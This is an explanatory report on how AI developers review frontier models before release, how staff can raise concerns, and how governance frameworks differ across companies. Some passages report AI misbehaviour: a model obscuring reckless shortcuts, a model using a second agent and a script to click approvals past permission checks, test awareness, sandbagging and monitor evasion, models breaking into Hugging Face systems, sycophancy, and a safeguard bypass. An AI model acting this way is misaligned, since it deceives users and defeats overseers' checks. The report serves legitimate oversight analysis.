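# How large AI developers handle staff concerns before a model's release, and what outside scrutiny can achieve

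## How AI models reach the public and who can object on the way

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write text and computer code, answer expert-level questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies competing to build these models include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Each company decides whether a new model is fit for *release*, meaning use by people outside the company, and on what conditions. Employees are often the first to question that decision because they test and use the model for weeks before outsiders can, and the press reported such concerns among staff as recently as November 2026. Employees can object to a release, but only a few have the authority to stop it.

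### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, divides the making of a model into stages that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean very large amounts of text, images and other data. In *pre-training*, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model picks up general patterns from that data. The training procedure does this by adjusting the model's *weights*, the numbers that fix how strongly its parts act on one another. In *post-training*, developers refine the result, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks harmful requests. Finally, the company puts the system into use and monitors how it behaves.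 Along the way, it saves and tests *checkpoints*, versions of the model from particular points in training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model on 7 April, gives an unusually full account of one model's path to release, which makes it easier to see where someone could have stopped it. Early results during training suggested a large jump in ability. Managers can pause or end a training run at this stage, but hardly anyone beyond the staff who read the results is in a position to ask them to. Anthropic continued, and added a new step. With earlier models, employees could start using a saved version of the model as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. This time the company kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team of specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments. For example,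 they replayed a week of real coding requests and tried to induce the model to copy its own weights out of the company. The team found no sign of coherent hidden goals, and research leaders lifted the block. *Internal deployment*, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, began on 24 February.

The 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents in which the model took reckless shortcuts to finish a task and sometimes tried to obscure what it had done. Nearly all involved early versions. Anthropic says the review missed this behaviour because it is rare and appears mostly in very long working sessions, which the company's tests imitate badly, and because a small group working for a day could not reproduce the variety of ordinary use. Anthropic changed the training in response. It could also have stopped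 staff from using the model at this point, and any employee who used it could have asked for that.

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the general public. Through a programme named Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. The company's safety framework, its published rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it must have, did not require this restriction.

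Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with new filters on cybersecurity and biology. It gave vetted partners the same underlying model with some filters lifted, under the name Mythos 5. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access by foreign nationals, and the company switched the models off for all users because it could not check nationality in real time. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, notes that the bar extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that Washington also asked OpenAI to confine its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes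 as a fragile truce. The only compulsory stop for this family of models therefore came from outside Anthropic after release, and only people inside the company had an opportunity to stop them earlier.

OpenAI has since adopted a similar sequence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) before staff could use it, and internal use was then restricted for a period. The company paused internal work that did not meet the new safeguards. However, OpenAI's period of limited outside access was much shorter than Anthropic's. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that selected organisations received Astra first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. That leaves objectors little time to act on what early users find.

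### Why tests on one model may not settle the next

A new model may pose new dangers without being larger than the last, because size and capability are different things, though discussions of risk often confuse them. A model's size is the number of weights it has, and its capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do. Larger models usually take more data and computing power to train. For a long time, models became more capable largely by becoming larger, but Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Developers can also give a small model much of a powerful model's ability by training it on the powerful model's outputs.

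A new model can behave better than its predecessor on tests the predecessor passed and still be less safe. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview behaved better than its predecessor on essentially every available measure, yet judged the overall risk from misbehaviour to be higher, though still very low. The model misbehaved less often, but it was more capable and people trusted it with more, so a rare failure could do more damage. OpenAI reported similarly mixed results for Astra. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, but it was also better at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, which is one of the things the company's monitors read.

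Tests also become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview scored so high on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they no longer distinguished levels of danger, and the company had to rely on trends and its own staff's impressions. Models can recognise a test, too. Researchers who examined Mythos Preview's internal activity found signs, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, that it was considering whether it was being tested. Some evidence about the final version was indirect. Outside biology experts worked with an earlier checkpoint, and Anthropic inferred from automated scores that the final version had comparable abilities.

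Earlier tests still provide evidence about the next model, but that evidence is weaker when the jump in ability is bigger. Developers can also become less confident with experience. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain.

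### The ethical questions that staff raise

Some questions concern harm to a product's users. Before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic knew that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the company dealt with this largely by changing its chat service's standing instructions to the model, and left a fix through training for later. Colleagues could reasonably disagree about whether that was enough. Other questions concern misuse, where the user harms someone else. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance, which is as useful to criminals as to defenders.

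Bias and labour are older concerns. In February 2024 Google's Gemini generated historically inaccurate pictures, including some of Nazi soldiers as people of colour, and refused some requests for images of white people. Google paused the feature. Labour concerns involve the people, often hired through outside firms, who rate a model's answers or try to provoke bad ones. Anthropic states that it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe conditions, but the statement leaves open how anyone verifies this. Military use drew protest in 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage.

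Small losses of human control over AI models already occur. After being blocked from switching off permission checks, an early version of Mythos Preview started a second agent and wrote a script that pressed the approval key on the user's behalf. Anthropic believes that the model was trying to finish its task and had no goal of its own, but its actions still removed the user from a decision that the software reserved for a person.

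Finally, some employees ask whether the model itself can be wronged. Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain whether its models have experiences or interests that matter morally. For Mythos Preview, it commissioned assessments from the research organisation Eleos AI Research and a clinical psychiatrist. The evidence is hard to interpret because training shapes what a model outputs about itself. Mythos 5.1's answers in interviews about its circumstances often included this point.

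An employee's chance of being heard depends partly on which of these questions they raise. Bengio and colleagues observe that most safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and that only a minority cover issues such as large-scale discrimination. Someone worried about the treatment of data workers may find no rule to appeal to.

### What insiders know and outsiders do not

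Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company published its account of the incidents. Outsiders learned the details because Anthropic chose to disclose them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that no standard procedure exists for such reporting. A California law requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and a European code of practice asks for a description of how a model is used. Neither specifies which facts about internal use developers should disclose.

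The facts in question are often mundane, such as how long models inside the company work before a human steers them, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much of the company's computing power goes to models that the public cannot use. An engineer may know these facts from daily work, while a regulator has to know enough to ask about them and then rely on the reply.

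Companies have real reasons to limit what they disclose, because disclosure can reveal research plans to competitors, help attackers get round safeguards, or prompt rivals to speed up their own internal work. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. They concede that a company could still be embarrassed if a regulator dislikes what it finds. The company would also write the summary itself, so employees who can compare it with what the company does remain an important check.

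Insiders can miss risks too, though. Many employees see only their own part of the work, and Anthropic admits that it did not grasp how risky the early versions of Mythos Preview were when it first used them. Outsiders sometimes find what staff have missed. The export controls on Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around its safeguards, but they were testing a model that was already a product. Before release, outside testers depend on the access the company grants, and Anthropic still runs most of its tests itself.

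### Why a company may release a model despite doubts

The most familiar reason is competition, since a company that waits has no guarantee that its rivals will too. In April Anthropic called it "alarming" that the world seemed on course for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. In June it released the most capable model it had ever made generally available. This may be inconsistent, or it may reflect the position of a company that cannot bind its rivals. Anthropic argues that strong regulation should apply equally to all frontier developers. But its safety and commercial motives are not always easy to separate. For example, Fable 5 has filters against helping others build frontier models. Anthropic justifies these by the danger of speeding up AI development, but they also protect its business.

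Developers also have a financial reason to avoid delaying a release, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and each week of delay postpones the income that pays for it. Anthropic expected very high demand when it launched Fable 5.

Delaying a model that does substantial good also does some harm to the people it would have helped. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that its models had helped defenders secure critical software and that its specialists had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. These are the company's own figures, and it has an interest in them, but the argument does not depend on the exact numbers. Anthropic reasoned this way about Mythos Preview, judging that the benefits, above all in cyber defence, justified risks it considered manageable.

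Informed people may also disagree about the size of a risk. The dispute over Fable 5 was about one report, which the US government considered serious enough for immediate controls. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. It concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to its new model. It still built a new filter, even though this meant blocking more harmless requests. Like the government in this case, an employee who objects to a release may be right to be alarmed by what is known at the time but unable to prove that the danger is new.

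### Voice and exit

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, supplied the usual terms for what an employee with doubts about a model can do. People who see a firm, an organisation or a state getting worse can use *voice*, by trying to change it from within through complaint, protest or proposal, or they can choose *exit* and leave. Loyalty holds people back from leaving and so gives voice time to work. At an AI developer, voice may be a blunt paragraph in a test report, a question to a manager or a formal complaint, while exit means resigning.

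Resignation sends a clear signal, but the person who resigns will not see later versions of the model. Hirschman worried that those who care most about quality may be the first to leave, which leaves an organisation with fewer people able to correct it. Yet objections carry little weight if everyone knows that the person making them will stay regardless. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, 745 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and he returned within days. The threat to leave gave their objection force because nearly the whole staff made it. A single researcher who doubts the safety of a release has much less bargaining power.

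## How companies review a model before release

An employee who has doubts about a model has the best chance of influencing the company's decision during the *release review*, the internal procedure for deciding whether to release a model and on what conditions. For the most serious risks, the review follows the company's safety framework, which sets *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have since published rules of this kind, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta.

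OpenAI's framework covers only dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Smaller dangers, including many that staff worry about, go through ordinary product checks, and companies publish much less about those.

### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out in some detail who does what. Its second version, published that April, still applied when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. It reaches "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route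 to severe harm. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development, even if nobody plans to release it.

Testing starts with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI sets a score in advance that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. Testers run the model at its most powerful settings and use a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, since refusals would hide what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

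Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. In reaching a conclusion, the group considers the scores, how reliable the tests were, and any other evidence it has.

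If the model has crossed a threshold, the group needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. It sets out the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or propose stricter conditions.

OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Company leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any disagreement among them. Leadership may decide without the group, and OpenAI says so explicitly to prevent members from holding up a launch by withholding their advice. The board is the only formal check on the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and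 review decisions, and the board can reverse them. But OpenAI does not need the board's approval before a launch, so this power depends on directors hearing of a problem in time.

Employees outside the group can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. They can also report a suspected breach through the company's policy on raising concerns. It is hard to judge how well this works in practice. In Obsolete's article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published on the day the second version appeared, a former employee recalled never being able to tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it, though that complaint concerns the earlier rules. Obsolete also noted that the new rules did not identify the group's members, although a spokesperson named its chair at the time, Sandhini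 Agarwal.

The time allowed for testing matters as much as the procedure. Shortly before the new version came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The spokesperson replied that the company's practices remained rigorous and that the description was not very fair. But if the report was right, some of the deep dives the group may request would be impossible, because a study in a biology laboratory takes longer than a few days.

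### Who can refuse a launch at the other companies

Anthropic has given one reviewer a share in the release decision. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided together whether a model met these conditions. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, before going ahead. An officer who disagreed could therefore do more than write a critical memo. However, the officer was a company insider, as Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took the post in 2024.

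Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July. The policy keeps the post of Responsible Scaling Officer but now relies much more on *risk reports*, which are written assessments of the danger that the company's models pose. Outside reviewers examine some of these reports. Under the earlier rules, an internal critic could point to a required safeguard that was missing. A critic of a risk report may have to show that the company's overall judgement is mistaken, which is harder and leaves more room for honest disagreement.

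Reviewers at Google DeepMind have more formal power than those at OpenAI because they can refuse to approve a release, whereas OpenAI's committee can only advise. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated to version 3.1 in April, identifies "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, its developers write a *safety case*, a checkable argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind (2025) committed to making such a model generally available only if the appropriate governance body approves the safety case. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and the applications that use the models go through further reviews. The forum is still part of the company whose models it reviews. The newsletter analysis *Google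 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several of the April changes but criticises the new governance section as thin and finds little external accountability for the company's internal judgements.

Microsoft and Meta both leave the release decision to senior management. Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, staff assess a model before and after adding safeguards and recommend whether to release it. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then decide. Microsoft also promised to pause development and release if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Under Meta's framework, published the same month, a leadership team approves a release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. Meta promised not to release a model whose risk it rated high and to stop developing one whose risk it rated critical. However, it reserved the critical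 rating for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that gave attackers help available elsewhere might not be rated critical.

| Company | Who assesses the model | Who makes the final decision | Can a reviewer block a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | No |
| Anthropic (2025 rules) | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Only the Responsible Scaling Officer |
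| Google DeepMind | Teams that prepare the safety case | Launch Review forum | The forum can, as a body |
| Microsoft (2025 rules) | Staff who assess risks and safeguards | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates | No |
| Meta (2025 rules) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | No |

### The Astra decision

OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, had never applied to a real model until the summer of 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before. A model meets the threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also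 meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached the Critical level or that the company forecasts will reach it, so OpenAI did not need to be certain before acting. Under the entry for Critical cybersecurity ability, the company must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not done so by August 2026, and the framework's appendix gave examples of safeguards for High models only.

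In response, OpenAI imposed stricter security rules that put some internal work on Astra on hold. The rules included isolated test environments, tighter limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and better protection for its weights. Monitoring software began checking Astra's written reasoning wherever the model worked as an agent, including during training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also voluntarily told the US administration that it planned to delay the release.

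According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, many Astra workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems, giving priority to safety research. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it covered. If the monitors found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they paged the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the work. This procedure gave some employees authority to stop a model's work, but it did not give them a say over its release.

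Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads "halt". Development of Astra slowed but did not stop, because work that met the new controls continued. A strict reader would call that a breach. A more generous reader would say that the instruction applies only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and that OpenAI did so on the day it announced the finding. The second reading is possible but difficult to test, because the framework contained no Critical standard to compare the new controls with.

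Over the following weeks, OpenAI gathered more evidence, which it presented on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two unreported flaws. Working with experts, Astra also built an attack that took effect when a well-protected browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

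In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol, and OpenAI added further filters to catch what got through. At first, only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack surrounding systems when it could not solve a task honestly. Several weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had actually done this during an evaluation, breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

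OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after classing it as Critical. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026), published with the model, reported that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Monitoring was one of the safeguards the release depended on. OpenAI responded that testers had instructed the model to evade detection in these cases, and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the model's system card to explain how the test modelled on the Hugging Face attack related to Astra's training, and added that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. A member of the Safety Advisory Group could reasonably have wanted that caveat before the launch.

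The threshold had been theoretical, but it now delayed a commercially important model and imposed burdensome controls on the company's own researchers, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell how much of this was due to the reviewers. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed who made the August decision, while the company was also denying a report that it had disbanded the team responsible for such assessments.

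### When a rule has two readings

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The group argued that a High rating also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

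OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. The Safety Advisory Group had confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and had relied on substitute tests.

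The framework's wording supports the critics slightly more than it supports OpenAI. In the entry for High cybersecurity ability, the list of required safeguards includes protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, and it doesn't mention autonomy. The autonomy condition appears next to that list, in the description of the danger the safeguards are meant to address, so someone inside the company might reasonably read the two together. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published its interpretation with the model, and outsiders who read the rule differently could not object before the release. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

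### The GPT-4o update that testers thought felt off

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them. It praised poor ideas, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or their real interests is called *sycophancy*.

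OpenAI published an unusually candid account of its review on 2 May. The update had gone through automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests for serious harms, and a trial in which a small share of users received the new version. The automated results looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Expert testers also talked to each new model before launch, in what staff called "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy.

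Managers therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and an uneasy impression that nobody could yet explain. They chose the numbers, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a particularly poor guide because people tend to like flattery, so a model that flatters will do well when users are asked which model they prefer. Training had the same weakness, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

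OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then changed its approval process so that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a release even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, test for sycophancy before launch, and let volunteers try some models early.

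The Preparedness Framework would not have caught the problem. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had published the version that removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. That may be right for a framework about mass casualties, but it left a change in how a model influenced a very large number of people to the ordinary product review, where a tester's doubts had no formal weight. The new launch rules address this gap. It is uncertain whether they would stop a release that had a strong commercial case, since OpenAI's managers still decide when a doubt is serious enough to block one.

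### The Bard review

The impressions of GPT-4o's testers reached the decision-makers, but at Google in 2023 there was a dispute over whether reviewers' warnings had reached them unaltered. Google was preparing Bard, a chatbot it later renamed Gemini, in response to the success of ChatGPT. Before the launch, it reviewed Bard under its AI Principles, the company's public commitments on responsible AI. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former senior employee alleges that the reviewers judged Bard unsafe and advised against launching it, and that Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation team, edited their responses before passing the review to company leaders.

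Gennai rejected this accusation when the press first reported it in April 2023. She told The New York Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she had not made the decision alone, and that she had sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders from research, product and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with disclaimers and stronger safeguards. Fox Business reported that she also defended her decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that the usual review steps did not typically apply to demonstrations. Google dismissed the former employee's claims as old, inaccurate and one person's view.

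Nobody outside Google can tell who is right without seeing the document before and after her edits. But both accounts agree that a manager could change the reviewers' text before it reached the people who made the decision. Even if every change was an improvement, the reviewers could not be sure that leaders would see their recommendation as they wrote it. A company could easily prevent this kind of dispute by sending leaders the original findings along with the manager's comments.

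The former employee, the only source for these claims, described other weaknesses. Reviewers received requests through an online form that sent no alerts, so a request could sit unread while a reviewer was away. Some reviewers lacked a technical background. Reviewers could ask a product team to run a test, but the team could refuse because it answered to different managers. Google has since reorganised the work, and new models now need approval from its Launch Review forum.

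### Rules that companies write and rewrite

The companies write these frameworks, decide how to apply them, and can change them when they become inconvenient. Critics see this as the basic flaw in the arrangement, and some evidence supports them. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models that outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Axios reported that the company's stated reason was that pausing while other developers pressed ahead could leave the world less safe. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, welcomed the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Obsolete reported that he was referring to an abandoned promise to test versions of models given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering.

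OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. These are serious conditions, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

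The companies answer that a rule written before there is evidence is often a bad rule. When Anthropic (2026) announced that it was rewriting its policy, it said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of use. In its framework, OpenAI gives a similar reason for the 2025 revision. Later events supported the point, because a company that had kept its original rules would have been less safe. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated back to 2023, well before any model approached the Critical level. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced monitoring that also covers training and testing, which its previous monitoring had covered only in part.

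Revisions can also make a framework stricter. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in certain fields to its framework and raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover threats from insiders and well-resourced criminals. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework better than its predecessor on the danger of misaligned models used inside the company. It also said that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework committed the company to little.

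The companies are right that the rules have to change, but the objection is about who changes them and when. A revision is easiest to trust if the company makes it before the model it affects is ready, explains what evidence prompted it, and has someone other than the executive who wants to launch approve it. Google's April revision at least explains the evidence reasonably well. OpenAI did not issue its clarification for GPT-5.3-Codex until the model was ready. OpenAI's chief executive also decides on both launches and changes to the framework, after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. Anthropic's 2025 rules were stronger here, because the board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic still withdrew its pause commitment, but the chief executive could not have done so alone.

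Since January 2026, California has limited this freedom slightly by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they may still write and amend the framework themselves. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it now designates as the framework required by the law. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach to the most serious risks. A breach of the Preparedness Framework alone may therefore be harder to pursue in California than the Midas Project assumed in February.

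*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This would move the review weeks or months earlier, when an objection is easier to act on. OpenAI had not finished its replacement for the Preparedness Framework when it published the paper. Unless the new framework changes who decides, the chief executive will judge whether the documentation is good enough.

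## What studies of ethics staff have found

*Responsible AI staff* are employees whose job is to find and reduce the ethical or social harms of AI products, such as bias or loss of privacy. Most of these harms fall outside the companies' safety frameworks, and the staff rarely have the authority to stop a launch, so they try to change products during development. They use impact assessments, checklists, advice to the product team and, if those fail, appeals to senior managers. Researchers have interviewed many of these employees and largely agree on the obstacles they face, but know much less about how often the work makes a product safer.

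### What 161 studies report

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It includes only research that involved people working in industry, which excludes papers that only proposed a tool or a set of principles. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Twenty-eight used surveys, 26 used workshops and only two included a controlled experiment.

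Some practices have improved. In the earlier studies, employees who tested models for bias often did so on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment. Studies since 2023 describe specialised jobs, standard documentation and regular fairness tests, which check whether a system works worse for some groups than for others. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets.

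The obstacles to responsible AI work have changed less. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than building and launching AI systems. Practitioners described shortages of staff, time and money throughout the period, and many studies link these shortages to burnout. More than 120 studies found that even people assigned to the work often lack the necessary expertise, and more than 100 found the available guidance too abstract to apply to a real product. Startups struggle more than large companies because they are trying to survive and seldom have a dedicated team.

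The evidence for the obstacles is stronger than the evidence for the improvement. Dozens of research teams heard the same complaints about resources from different people in different years. The evidence for the improvement comes mostly from comparing people interviewed before 2022 with other people interviewed later, who may have worked at better companies. One exception is a study that followed the same 26 practitioners, interviewing them in 2020 and 2023. They thought AI ethics had come to matter more, but this was their impression and not a measure of what their companies did.

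Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft is one of the companies whose conduct is in question, so the favorable findings warrant some caution. The main finding warrants less, because it is unflattering to the industry. A bigger limitation is that most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, where they expect the speed and the stakes to create different problems. Applying the findings to a frontier model's release therefore involves some guesswork.

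### How staff try to change a product

In an *impact assessment*, the product team sets out whom a system will affect and how it might harm them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies. A few described compulsory assessments at the start of development. If the answers revealed a "sensitive use", a committee had to approve the product. The interviewees generally liked this arrangement because it caught problems that inexperienced teams would miss. It works only if the committee can reject a product and the team completes the assessment early enough for the answers to affect the design.

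A checklist does little by itself. Interviewees valued checklists mainly because an answer could alert an expert, who would then talk to the product team at more length. So the company must employ such experts and give them time to do this. To test a model for fairness, the product team also usually needs to know which group each person belongs to, and companies often restrict the collection of that information.

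Even with the data, people can misuse the tools. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure their software offered without understanding what each one meant, then picked some of the results to defend the model. Other engineers wanted a pass mark, and asked one of Ali's interviewees whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. Often there was no agreed threshold in law or research.

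Ethics staff can help a product team most when they advise it early, and they need an ally inside the team. Product managers control the schedule and much of the budget, including any money for relabelling a faulty dataset. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when they had to either rush a correction or launch late. One interviewee, whom the study calls Dave, found out who had the most influence in a team and made sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered instead to help make a better product. Teams listen to this approach, but it suits only harms that also make the product worse. It is little use when the right advice is to leave AI out of a feature, and several interviewees had come across such cases.

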